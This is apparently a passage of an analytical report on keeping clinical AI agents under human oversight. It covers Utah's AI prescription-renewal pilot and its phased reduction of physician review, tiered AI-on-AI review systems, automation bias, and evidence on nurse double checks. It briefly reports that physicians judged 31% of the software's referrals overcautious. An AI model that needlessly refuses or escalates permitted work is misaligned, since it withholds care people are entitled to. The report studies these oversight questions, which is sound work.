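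A more radical argument is that requiring a human signature makes care worse. A viewpoint in the medical journal JAMA, quoted by TechTarget, predicts that AI alone will probably do better than physicians working with AI in the thinking parts of medicine. If so, clinicians would overrule more good proposals than bad ones. The viewpoint's authors include the chief executive of a health AI company and a technology investor. They expect AI to be ready for "maybe many" tasks by 2030, so their prediction is not about hospital wards in 2026.

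### The AMA's conditions for clinical authority

In June 2026 the American Medical Association wanted AI tools to work at the direction of the treating physician. The framework for agentic AI that it released on 13 October leaves more room for change. According to a summary that Kallur co-wrote for the National Law Review, its central principle is that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". The framework asks four questions:

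- What clinical function does the AI perform, for which patients and in what setting?
- What shows that it can perform this function, and what happens if it fails?
- What may it do, under what conditions and with what oversight?
- Who is responsible for its risks and outcomes?

The worse the consequences of failure, the more rigorously the evidence should be reviewed. Each participant's responsibility should depend on their authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. The AMA also recommends revisiting the second and third questions often, so an agent could lose authority as well as gain it.

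On the night ward, a hospital would have to answer these questions separately for bed moves and heparin doses, even if the same agent proposes both, because a year of sensible bed moves is no evidence that the agent can dose a blood thinner.

The framework is not binding and, as Kallur summarises it, sets no error rate or number of cases at which a human signature can be dropped. Utah has set numbers for that decision.

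### Utah's plan for withdrawing review

Utah's pilot of prescription renewal software from a company called Doctronic is a useful example because the plan specifies when physicians stop checking each decision. The pilot serves people at home, so it differs in important ways from a hospital ward. State and federal laws do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

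The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 even though it is titled a draft. Patients prove their identity and upload a photograph of the pill bottle or its label. The software looks for a more recent prescription in a national database, then asks about side effects, other medicines, recent illness and overdue blood tests. If the answers fit its guidelines, it renews the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it sends the case to a physician. It must also do so whenever the patient asks. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from AI and can refer it to one of the company's physicians.

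Physicians' review shrinks in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal decision, before the pharmacy receives the prescription |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone later | A monthly sample of 5–10% of renewals |

*AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, described a stricter version, in which physicians check the first 250 prescriptions in each medication class before the software handles that class alone. The agreement sorts its drugs into nine classes, so on that reading physicians might check 2,250 prescriptions in advance.

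The drug list has 192 entries. The agreement excludes controlled substances, new prescriptions and changes to treatment, and Becker's also reported exclusions for pain management drugs, ADHD medicines and injections. The list still includes common painkillers such as ibuprofen. It also includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, which can cause serious bleeding, and flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that can itself cause dangerous rhythms. Renewing these drugs may be routine, but a mistaken renewal could do serious harm.

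From phase 2 on, a prescription could carry the name of a prescriber who had not seen it. Utah has promised not to take licensing action against prescribers merely for relying on the software and letting renewals go out under their names, as long as they have no direct contact with the patient. Injured patients can still sue the company. That fits the AMA's idea that whoever has control should bear responsibility, but it leaves the signature with little meaning.

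### What the pilot has found so far

In its first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. The software referred the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, and physicians considered 31% of these referrals overcautious.

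In six or seven of every 100 requests, the software would have renewed the prescription when the physician wanted more information. Some of these patients would probably have got the same prescription after a blood test, so not all of these renewals would have been errors. But a 9% disagreement rate is too high to say that approvals are almost never refused.

The 91% may also overstate how well the AI performed. Physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily miss a symptom it had not asked about. They also worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small, as Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* points out. The state has started an independent review.

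About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its software and its physicians as posing no, minor or minor-to-moderate risk. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone deliberately misusing the system might exploit, though the state thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The state did not yet have robust evidence that patients benefited.

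In July, physicians were still reviewing every renewal, and the company expected to move to full automation soon, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). If phase 1 still covered 250 patients in total, fewer than 250 people had used the service in about six months. All the published results come from this phase, so they don't measure how the software performs without physician review.

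Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that by October the experiment had grown to four pilots, run by Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and that Intermountain and University of Utah Health had signed on. Health systems have fuller records than an online service and see many patients again, so they should be better able to find out what happens after a prescription renewal. Doctronic's original 12-month term ends in late October 2026, and the agreement allows one extension of up to a year.

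### What 250 clean cases prove

Suppose phase 1 had gone perfectly, with 250 renewals and no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in 250 independent cases is (1 − p)²⁵⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)²⁵⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.012

A perfect record in 250 cases is therefore compatible with an error rate of up to about 1.2%, or 120 errors in 10,000 renewals. The shortcut used earlier for blocked orders, known as the rule of three, gives the same answer by dividing 3 by the number of clean cases.

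An error rate of 1.2% might be acceptable for mistakes that a phone call can fix. Severe errors must be much rarer, and 250 cases are too few to show that they are.

| True rate of severe errors | Chance of seeing none in 250 cases | Clean cases needed to rule out this rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8% | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 78% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 98% | About 30,000 |

Even a system that made a severe error once in every 1,000 renewals would have about a four in five chance of completing phase 1 without one.

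The total also doesn't show differences between drugs. Only five of the 192 entries are in the class that contains blood thinners. If patients were spread evenly over the list, six or seven of the first 250 would be taking one of these drugs, and even with no errors in so few patients, the true error rate could be over a third. Real patients will not be spread evenly, but a count for each class is much safer than a single total.

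The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they notice 80%, the upper bound rises from 1.2% to 1.5%. It further assumes that the software stays the same, but in its proposal Doctronic promises regular updates and training that takes account of patients' outcomes, and after a substantial update the old record is evidence only about the earlier version.

Sampling in phase 3 would be slow to reveal a rare problem. Suppose the software handles 1,000 renewals a month and makes a severe error in one of them. A reviewer who checks 5–10% of renewals would come across one every 10 to 20 months on average. Pharmacists or patients might report one sooner, but it would be better to review every blood thinner renewal and fewer vitamin D renewals.

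### What the critics want and how supporters reply

Utah's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after it had begun. Eleven of its 14 members signed a letter dated 20 April (ABC News placed it in March) asking the state to suspend the agreement while medical professionals reviewed it (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026; KSL, *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?*). The board argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, in which someone has to reassess the dose, the side effects and whether the drug still works. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

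Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, said in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that a patient who comes in for a renewal may mention a headache or a rash, and the clinician has to work out whether the drug is causing it. Doctronic's software asks about new symptoms, but a patient may not think a headache is worth typing.

Other critics object to how the state gives permission. ABC News reported that the five people who oversee the programme are AI specialists and that none is a doctor. Michelle Mello of Stanford warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor makes large changes to an accepted tool without the level of scrutiny it first received. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania does not oppose AI prescribing but wants it to require something like a licence, with standards as demanding as those for doctors.

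The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), issued a day after the board's letter, replied in part that physicians were reviewing every recommendation. This was true of phase 1, but the board was mainly worried about renewing medicines automatically, which the later phases move toward.

Supporters reply more convincingly that critics compare the software with an ideal appointment. Doctronic claims in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient. If so, software that asks every patient about side effects might catch more problems than the doctor's office does. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) similarly compares the advantages of giving the software access to patients' health records with what clinicians usually know when they renew a drug.

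Ordinary care is the right comparison, but the pilot has not measured how often ordinary renewals go wrong. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Politico that the AI is "infinitely safer than a human doctor", but no published result supports this. In the company's own study of 500 urgent-care cases, the AI's treatment plans matched the clinicians' in 99.2% of cases, but its main diagnosis matched in only 81%. Treating a new illness is also a different task from renewing a prescription. Both sides would get better evidence from a trial that randomly assigned patients to the software or their usual clinic and counted harmful renewals and missed doses in both groups.

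### AI reviewers in place of a second signer

A hospital could also require fewer human signatures by having another AI system do the second check. In *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) built such a system, modelled on how nurses, doctors and specialists pass cases upwards.

One program chooses the roles a case needs, such as nurse or cardiologist, and another assigns each role to one of three tiers. A language model plays each role. It returns a risk level from low to critical, a confidence score, its reasons, and a yes or no on whether to escalate. A single yes, or a joint decision by the tier, escalates the case if the tier above has a reviewer. That reviewer can take the case or send it back with comments. Another model then reads all the opinions and writes the final assessment.

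The system can also call in a clinician, and often did so when its reviewers were confident but rated the risk as high or critical. This is sensible because a confident model can still be wrong, and an error would do the most harm in these cases.

Kim and colleagues tested the system on five safety benchmarks, including medical triage and attempts to provoke unsafe answers. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model, it had the highest average score on all five, but on three of them its lead over the next best method was smaller than the variation reported in the scores. The largest gain was in triage, from 57.1 to 62.0. Newer models would probably score higher, but a triage score of 62 is weak evidence for letting a heparin order proceed without a pharmacist. None of the benchmarks involved approving orders for patients on a ward.

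In a separate triage study, adding feedback from clinicians raised the system's accuracy from 40% to 60%, which is a reason to use AI reviewers alongside people. In their own comparison of methods, Kim and colleagues rate human oversight as the least likely to fail but the hardest to scale.

Removing the lowest tier reduced safety the most, and putting stronger models there improved it. A hospital that uses AI to decide which proposals people see should therefore use its best model for the first step, because a case wrongly passed as safe there may get no further review.

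Reviewers built on the same model are likely to share errors. Telling one copy to act as a nurse and another as a cardiologist changes what they focus on, but both learned from the same data. If the model has learned something false about a drug, every role may repeat it. Higher tiers may also read the lower tiers' opinions before forming their own, so their reviews are not independent. In Kim and colleagues' tests, a majority vote among several agents scored lower than a single agent given no examples on three of the five benchmarks, so adding reviewers does not reliably help.

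Different models would probably make fewer of the same errors, but for Proposal B they would still need the original weight record, as a human second signer would. At three in the morning, an AI reviewer that opens the record might do better than a tired pharmacist who has only the agent's summary. A hospital could test this by planting errors, as it might with two human signers.

Even a good AI reviewer would not be a full second signer, because it holds no licence and cannot be held accountable for the decision. It is most useful as an extra check before the signers see a proposal, or when a small hospital has no second person available.

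### Withdrawing review on the night ward

Moves between ordinary beds are the best place to start, because staff notice most mistakes within hours and can reverse them. The charge nurse could approve the first 300 or so one by one. If none is wrong, the true error rate is probably below 1%. The software could then make the moves itself and show the charge nurse a list with an undo button. Later, someone might check only a sample. Like ClinGuard, the software should return to a stricter level when near-misses increase. It should also do so after a major update.

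Proposal A does not qualify because it also takes a patient off a heart monitor. The hospital could still automate the bed decision after a doctor has signed for the monitoring change.

Evidence builds up slowly for dangerous actions such as starting heparin. To rule out severe errors at a rate of 1 in 1,000, a hospital needs about 3,000 cases without one. A ward that starts two heparin infusions a week would take almost 29 years to reach that number. A hundred similar wards could do it together in 15 weeks, but only if the agent works equally well on all of them. The error in Proposal B came from one emergency department that recorded weights in pounds, so error-free records from the other 99 wards would not have revealed it.

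## Whether a second check catches errors

A second signer is meant to catch errors the first one missed. Most studies of second checks involve two nurses checking a medicine just before one of them gives it. A doctor and a pharmacist signing an order do a somewhat different job, but if second checks fail at the bedside, hospitals have less reason to trust them for orders signed in software.

### An early trial and a sceptical review

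*Double checking the administration of medicines* (Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara, 2012) describes a 1992 trial that compared paired and single nurses on three Australian wards for elderly patients. On one ward, two nurses gave medicines together for 23 weeks, then nurses worked alone for 23 weeks. A second ward did the reverse, and a third used two nurses throughout. The error rate was 2.12 per 1,000 medicines with two nurses (95% confidence interval 1.69 to 2.55) and 2.98 with one (2.45 to 3.51).

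This is a 29% reduction, close to the 30% that Patient Safety Solutions gives for the literature in general. *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* (Schwappach, Taxis and Pfeiffer, 2018) reports that the difference was statistically significant, but that the researchers who ran the trial questioned whether such a small effect mattered clinically. Per 1,000 medicines, the second nurse prevented fewer than one error, and working alone saved 17.1 hours of nursing time. Preventing one error therefore took about 20 hours of a nurse's time. That would be reasonable for a heparin overdose but excessive for a missed vitamin tablet, and the error rates don't distinguish between them.

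Other early figures are easy to misread. At a children's hospital in Glasgow, double checks may have helped even though 130 of 195 reported errors happened despite one. If nurses there double-checked 90% of doses, errors would have been about four times as common among the rest. After the hospital's pharmacy began having a second person check every drug it dispensed, reported dispensing errors fell from 9.8 to about 6 a year. This fall is weak evidence because, with so few reports, many errors probably went unrecorded.

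Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found 13 studies and rated three as good quality. One of the three showed a significant reduction in errors, one showed no association, and the third only measured how often nurses followed the policy. In the studies that measured adherence, nurses double-checked 52% to 97% of the doses they were supposed to. Only three studies reported whether checks were independent or primed by the first nurse's answer. None of the 13 measured harm to patients. Koyama and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence to say that double checks reduce errors or harm.

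### ISMP's reply

ISMP replied seven weeks later in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*. It agreed that good studies were scarce but disputed the conclusion. It argued that all seven studies comparing error rates, including both of the good ones, had found fewer errors with a double check.

That conflicts with Koyama and colleagues' count, perhaps because ISMP looked at the direction of each result, while Koyama's group looked at its statistical significance. One of the two good studies, *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018), was a simulation with 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses. According to researchers who later ran a large study in Sydney, 7 of the 21 pairs in the double-check group found planted errors, compared with 2 of the 22 pairs in the single-check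 group. The first rate is more than three times the second, but the numbers are small, and an exact test gives a p-value of about 0.07, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance. Four of the single-check pairs double-checked anyway, which may have narrowed the gap.

All seven studies in ISMP's count favoured double checks, which is some evidence that they help. If double checks made no difference, the chance of this happening would be 1 in 128. But five of the studies were of poor or fair quality, and the Sydney researchers judged that three of those five showed no evidence of an effect. Several weak studies can also favour double checks for a shared reason, for instance if wards that double-check more are also better staffed.

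ISMP's objection to the kind of policy the studies tested is more persuasive. ISMP recommends reserving double checks for the riskiest drugs, but only two of the studies looked at such checks, and over half covered all types of medicine. Koyama and colleagues had suggested that double checks might prevent little harm because few errors are harmful. ISMP replied that errors with high-alert medicines are much more likely to be catastrophic. This is plausible, but no study had measured harm, so neither side had data to support its view.

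The simulation offers little reassurance that a second check would catch the error in Proposal B, the heparin order based on a wrong weight. ISMP says that double checks helped less with a weight-based dosing error than with a wrong vial. Two-thirds of the double-checking pairs missed the planted errors, and in some pairs the second nurse rushed the first or talked them out of a justified concern.

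### What observers saw in Sydney

The largest study of double checks took place at a 340-bed children's hospital in Sydney in 2016. Over 22 weeks, trained observers watched 298 nurses on nine wards give 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. They recorded each dose and whether a second nurse checked it independently, incompletely, not at all, or after the first nurse had shared information that could influence the check. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared the observers' records with the patients' charts.

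Hospital policy required an independent double check for most medicines and included a flow chart of what each nurse should do. Of the 3,563 doses that needed this check, 36 (1.0%) received it, 3,296 (92.5%) had a primed check, and 231 (6.5%) had an incomplete check or none. Double-checking was optional for another 1,577 doses, mostly lower-risk medicines such as creams, vitamins and oral antibiotics, and nurses double-checked 416 of them.

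The researchers compared double-checked doses with the rest, adjusting for 13 characteristics of the patients, nurses and circumstances. An odds ratio below 1 means errors were less likely with a double check.

| | Double check required | Double check optional |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per 100 doses with a double check | 72 | 29 |
| Errors per 100 doses without a complete one | 71 | 37 |
| Odds ratio for an error (95% interval) | 0.89 (0.65–1.21) | 0.71 (0.54–0.95) |
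| Odds ratio for greater potential severity (95% interval) | 0.86 (0.65–1.15) | 0.75 (0.57–0.99) |

These error rates are hundreds of times higher than those in the 1992 trial, largely because the two teams counted differently. The Sydney team counted any departure from the order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error, and one dose could have several. About 40% of the doses that needed a double check had at least one error.

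When the policy required a second nurse to check, whether that check took place made no detectable difference. A likely reason is priming, where the first nurse's check shapes what the second expects to find, so both tend to miss the same errors.

Primed checks may still help, since the interval includes a reduction of about a third in the odds of an error. Only 231 doses were available for comparison, and some of those had a partial check. Nurses may also have skipped the check on doses they found easy, which would hide some of its benefit. But any benefit has to be weighed against the considerable time and money the checks take. Each check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average, not counting the time spent finding them. That added up to about 133 hours a day across the hospital and cost about A$2.7 million a year.

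The study provides even less evidence about independent checks. If these checks had no effect, about 14 or 15 of the 36 doses would have contained an error, but chance could easily have produced anything from 9 to 20. Even a substantial benefit might therefore have gone undetected, and the researchers had to analyse these doses together with those that had primed checks.

The better result for optional checks is harder to interpret. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask for one, perhaps because they were unsure, and a colleague who is asked a real question may look more carefully than one doing a routine check. But nurses were also less likely to double-check while multitasking, so they may have chosen to check partly because they were less busy. The researchers adjusted for experience and multitasking, but could not measure how worried a nurse was about a particular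 dose.

A second opinion can still be useful when the second doctor knows what the first one thinks. In a randomised trial in six French emergency departments, doctors briefly presented their patients to each other three times a day and received feedback. Adverse events fell significantly, mainly because there were fewer near misses, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Systematic crosschecking between emergency physicians may decrease adverse events*. The second doctor knew the first one's view but was asked to question the whole plan rather than confirm a number. A hospital might therefore want a second person to calculate a heparin rate independently, but to discuss openly whether the patient should have heparin.

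### Why nurses skip or dilute the check

The Sydney policy already explained what independence meant, so clearer wording alone would probably not have helped. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and found that the obstacles were mostly practical. Often no second nurse is free, colleagues keep interrupting, or the medicine room is too crowded for two people to work separately. Nurses are also more likely to skip the check when they know the drug or the patient well. Some junior nurses hesitate to ask a senior colleague for a check because they fear annoying them or seeming to doubt their expertise.

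Double-checking is least reliable at its hardest step, the independent dose calculation. Alsulami, Choonara and Conroy (2014), in *Paediatric nurses' adherence to the double-checking process during medication administration*, observed nurses at a British children's hospital. According to Zhao and colleagues' summary, the nurses followed 11 of the 15 checking steps more than 90% of the time but independently checked only about 30% of dose calculations. A separate calculation takes more time and concentration than reading a label together, and it is also the step most likely to expose a wrong dose.

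Training can fail if it does nothing about staffing. A neonatal intensive care unit in Malaysia gave its nurses feedback, lectures, posters and a written procedure. A year after the first observations, the proportion of drug calculations that a second nurse checked had fallen from 79.3% to 4.7%. The main reasons were that no second nurse was available and that nurses did not want to interrupt busy colleagues. An American children's hospital had more success when it built the check into the pause staff already took before a procedure. Two-person checks of infusion pumps rose from 0% to 90%, and staff caught four programming errors before they reached a patient.

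Some apparent successes may reflect only better paperwork. After one rehabilitation hospital introduced stickers for the second nurse to sign, documented insulin checks rose from 35% to 72%. A large Chinese hospital reported, based on inspections and nursing records, that staff followed its independent-check policy 100% of the time. The Sydney hospital would have scored over 90% on a simple count of double checks.

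Zhao and colleagues recommend independent checks, which is a sensible principle. At one point they claim that research has shown these checks to catch more dosing errors than primed checks, citing a review by Koyama and colleagues. But elsewhere they acknowledge that none of the studies in that review compared error rates for the two kinds of check.

Many nurses believe in double checks despite the weak evidence. Schwappach and colleagues surveyed 274 cancer nurses in three Swiss hospitals, and 92% thought the extra safety justified the resources. Yet 28% said the check was often a superficial routine, and 45% said both people sometimes make the same mistake. In addition, 30% said some colleagues relied too much on the second person, but only 15% admitted doing so themselves.

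Schwappach and colleagues cite a hospital where nurses strongly opposed a switch from double to single checks but welcomed it a year and a half later, saying it made them feel more accountable. A cancer centre in Singapore also dropped its mandatory double checks after failing to make them independent. It recorded six to eight errors a year before the change and four a year after it, but it counted only errors that staff reported, so the figures cannot show that the change was safe.

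### The Italian neonatal survey

A recent survey seems to contradict ISMP's advice to reserve double checks for a few drugs. *Medical error in neonatal units* (Massenzi, Parladori and colleagues, 2026) reports answers from 89 of 117 Italian neonatal units on how many medication errors they had in 2020 and how staff checked medicines during preparation.

| Double check during preparation | Units | Units reporting five or more errors |
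|---|---|---|
| All medicines | 30 | 8 (27%) |
| High-alert medicines only | 35 | 24 (69%) |
| None | 24 | 9 (38%) |

Units that double-checked only high-alert medicines had six times the odds of reporting five or more errors, compared with units that double-checked everything (95% interval 2.11 to 18.6). They also reported more errors than units with no double checks. The checks probably don't explain the whole pattern, because then checking high-alert medicines would be worse than checking nothing. The first comparison is therefore not enough to show that hospitals should check more.

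Differences in reporting are a more likely explanation. Units with electronic error reporting had nearly five times the odds of being in the high-error group, and units that allowed anonymous reports had about three times the odds. Units in northern Italy had more than 14 times the odds of those in the south and the islands. That gap seems more likely to come from northern hospitals recording more of their errors than from northern nurses being far more careless. The analysis of checking did not adjust for any of these differences.

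The counts are also doubtful. Staff answered in 2022 and 2023 about errors in 2020, and about 80% of units had no annual error report to consult. Over half reported fewer than five errors in the year, whereas observers in Sydney would have found more than that in ten doses that required a double check. Some units may also have introduced selective checks because they knew they had a problem. The survey is therefore weak evidence for extending double checks to every drug.

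### What a second person adds to scanners and pumps

A second nurse used to compare the patient's name, the drug and the dose with the chart by eye. Scanners now do much of this. In a Dutch study that Zhao and colleagues describe, barcode scanning linked to the electronic record completed five of the seven steps in the hospitals' double check. The nurses reported that it saved time, but the study did not measure whether it reduced errors.

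Infusion pumps can do some of the remaining work. Many have a drug library, which is a list of permitted doses and rates, and they warn the user or block the setting if it falls outside those limits. About 88% of American hospitals had such pumps in 2020, but only about 9–15% had connected them to the health record so that an order could set the pump without anyone typing in the rate.

*Evaluating the Impact of Smart Infusion Pump Interoperability* (Borrelli, Lucaci and colleagues, 2025) reviews three before-and-after studies of this connection. The kinds of error the connection is meant to prevent fell by 15.4% in one study and 54.8% in another. The 54.8% fall was at two children's hospitals where such errors were already rare, so it amounted to about one fewer error per 10,000 infusions. In the third study, in an Australian intensive care unit, the share of infusions with unintended discrepancies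 fell from 20.8% to 2.0%.

None of the studies measured harm, and other changes between the two periods could account for some of the improvement. The figures behind the 15.4% also contradict each other, since they show 117 preventable errors after the change but only 110 errors in total. Everyone who wrote the review works for Becton Dickinson, which sells infusion pumps. They also cite an analysis by the patient safety organisation ECRI, which estimated that drug libraries could have prevented 28% of infusion-related events and that connecting the pumps to the record could have prevented another 47%.

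The table gives a rough estimate, based on these percentages, of what a second nurse would add. It assumes that the second nurse stops 29% of the remaining errors, as in the 1992 trial, and that each check takes as long as it did then.

| Errors prevented by technology, per 100 | Errors remaining | Stopped by a second nurse | Nursing hours per error stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 29 | 20 |
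| 15 | 85 | 25 | 23 |
| 55 | 45 | 13 | 44 |
| 75 | 25 | 7 | 80 |

If technology prevented three-quarters of errors, as ECRI's estimate implies, each error that the second nurse stopped would take four times as much nursing time. The real figure could be lower if the remaining errors are easier for a person to spot than the ones the technology prevented, or higher if they are harder.

Like the scanner, the pump could miss the wrong weight in Proposal B, so someone still has to find out what the patient weighs. A connected pump would accurately load the wrong rate of 3,168 units an hour. If its limit were set per kilogram, it would calculate 18 units per kilogram from the same wrong weight and would not flag the rate. An absolute limit of, say, 2,500 units an hour would stop the infusion, but it would also stop the correct rate of 2,700 for a patient who really weighs 150 kg.

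With scanners and pumps in place, the second person should therefore spend the time checking information the devices don't verify, and should have specific instructions for doing so. Alsulami and colleagues describe a simulation in Toronto in which ten nurses checked chemotherapy pumps with two different checklists. The nurses caught 3 of 20 patient identity errors with the old checklist and 16 of 20 with the new one, which explicitly told them to check identity. The new checklist made no significant difference to how many pump programming errors they caught, and overall the nurses still missed 41% of errors. "Compare the weight with the original record" is likely to be a more useful instruction for a second signer than "check the order".

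### A trial of independent, primed and single checks

*Is independent double checking superior to single checking* describes a randomised trial that compares independent double checks with single checks in 41 two-hour simulations, with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. It examines how many errors nurses detect, how long the checks take and how experience and social dynamics affect them. Researchers plant the errors in a simulation, so they know which ones nurses miss. But simulations cannot measure harm to patients, and this one does not include the primed checks that were almost universal in Sydney.

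To settle the question, researchers would need to compare independent, primed and single checks on real wards. Each ward could use each method for a few months, in random order. The trial should cover a few drugs that meet ISMP's criteria for a double check, such as intravenous heparin, insulin and opioids. Chemotherapy would be difficult to study first because professional standards already require two people. Every ward should keep its scanners and pump limits, so that the trial measures what a second person adds to them.

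A trial comparing independent checks with primed ones, where the second nurse already knows the first nurse's answer, would need observers to confirm that the independent checks really were independent. If compliance were as low as it was in Sydney, most checks in both groups would be primed. Software that hides the first nurse's answer could help, and wards would need enough staff for a second nurse to be available.

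The main outcome should be harm, such as serious bleeding, dangerously low blood sugar or slowed breathing. Many of these events happen without any error, so reviewers who do not know which method a ward was using should judge whether a medication error contributed. Researchers should also record delays, since a patient with a clot could be harmed by waiting for the second nurse.

Such a trial would have to be large. If 40% of doses contain an error and a better check reduces this to 28%, researchers would need about 240 doses per method for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If errors harm 1% of patients and the check reduces this to 0.7%, also a 30% reduction, they would need about 15,000 patients per method. They would need even more because patients on the same ward tend to have similar results. The trial would take many hospitals and a lot of money, but the Sydney hospital alone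 was spending about A$2.7 million a year on its double checks.

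## Whether clinicians judge an AI proposal or only sign it

A nurse who hears a colleague's answer before checking it may simply confirm it, and a doctor who opens an AI agent's draft may do the same. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, leads clinicians to approve bad proposals. Clinicians also dismiss most of the warnings that hospital software shows them. Seeing too many unimportant warnings causes alert fatigue, a loss of attention that leads them to dismiss good warnings too. One doctor can easily do both in a single shift, since approving a draft and dismissing a warning are each the quickest way to clear the screen.

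### How often clinicians override warnings

Clinicians override most alerts about drug interactions. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites override rates of 49% to 96% across health systems, with a median of 87%. A more recent review, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, calls rates above 90% a robust finding across health systems and record software.

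More selective alerts can have much lower override rates. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers a warning against prescribing certain painkillers to patients whose genes make them slow to break the drugs down. Clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts, or 37%. For the same warning, the rate was 14% among inpatient prescribers and 52% in family and internal medicine.

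Much of that variation may reflect judgement rather than blind dismissal of alerts. Clinicians overrode 60% of the alerts about patients with a previous prescription for this kind of painkiller, but only 4% of the others (37 of 949). Many probably reasoned that the patient had already taken such a drug without trouble, though they may have been wrong about some of these patients.

An override rate is therefore hard to interpret until someone has judged the alerts themselves. At one academic medical centre described in *Using shared clinical decision support*, clinicians received an average of 48 alerts per admission, and reviewers later classed 92% of them as clinically insignificant, leaving about four that mattered. A doctor who overrode 92% of the alerts might have accepted exactly those four, or might have clicked at random and dismissed three or four of them. The centre withdrew the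 system and redesigned it with 75% fewer alerts, after which clinicians accepted it more readily.

### Physicians who received wrong advice

Researchers can measure automation bias by planting mistakes in AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes an experiment in which 44 physicians worked on six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). They were randomly assigned to receive either error-free suggestions or suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the physicians consulted the chatbot, and those exposed to the flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

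All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on AI, so such training does not remove the problem. Whether it reduces the problem cannot be determined from this trial, because there was no untrained group for comparison.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial, tested whether cues about the accuracy of AI advice help physicians judge it. In the trial, 72 AI-trained physicians assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which was deliberately wrong in three. The control group saw the advice alone. The treatment group was also told how accurate ChatGPT was on a benchmark and, for each case, saw an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour, both based on the average of ratings from three language models from different families. The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval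 1.4 to 13.9).

The interval is wide, and the trial cannot separate the effect of the general cue from that of the traffic light. The traffic light also depends on the other models detecting the mistake. If three models were given only the agent's summary of the heparin order in Proposal B, all three would probably give the order a green light, because they would not have the original weight record.

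Clinical experience seems to offer some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. A junior doctor alone at night is closer to the first group, but even the very experienced readers followed wrong suggestions more often than a hospital could tolerate.

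These experiments contain far more errors than most hospitals would accept in a product. In a crossover trial of an AI tool for lung pathology, the tool's prediction was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 observations, and 12 observations met a strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction (*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, 2026). If all 12 were among the 120, about one in ten wrong predictions misled the pathologists. That figure is probably low because they could see the tissue image, whereas the doctor who signs for heparin may have only the agent's account of the patient.

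The number of bad approvals depends on both rates:

bad approvals = proposals × share that are wrong × share of wrong ones that signers approve

If 2% of 1,000 proposals are wrong, signers who approve 10% of the wrong ones let two through, while signers who approve 65% let 13 through. A better agent makes fewer wrong proposals, but signers may approve a larger share of the wrong ones, because people who rarely see a mistake have less reason to look for one.

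### Coaching clinicians in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, has tried to get clinicians to pay more attention to warnings that matter. In its software, AI Consult, the clinician decides and the AI reviews the decision, which reverses the usual arrangement. GPT-4o runs in the background and returns one of three colours. Green shows a tick and needs no action. Yellow shows a bell that the clinician may open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but they can leave their decision unchanged.

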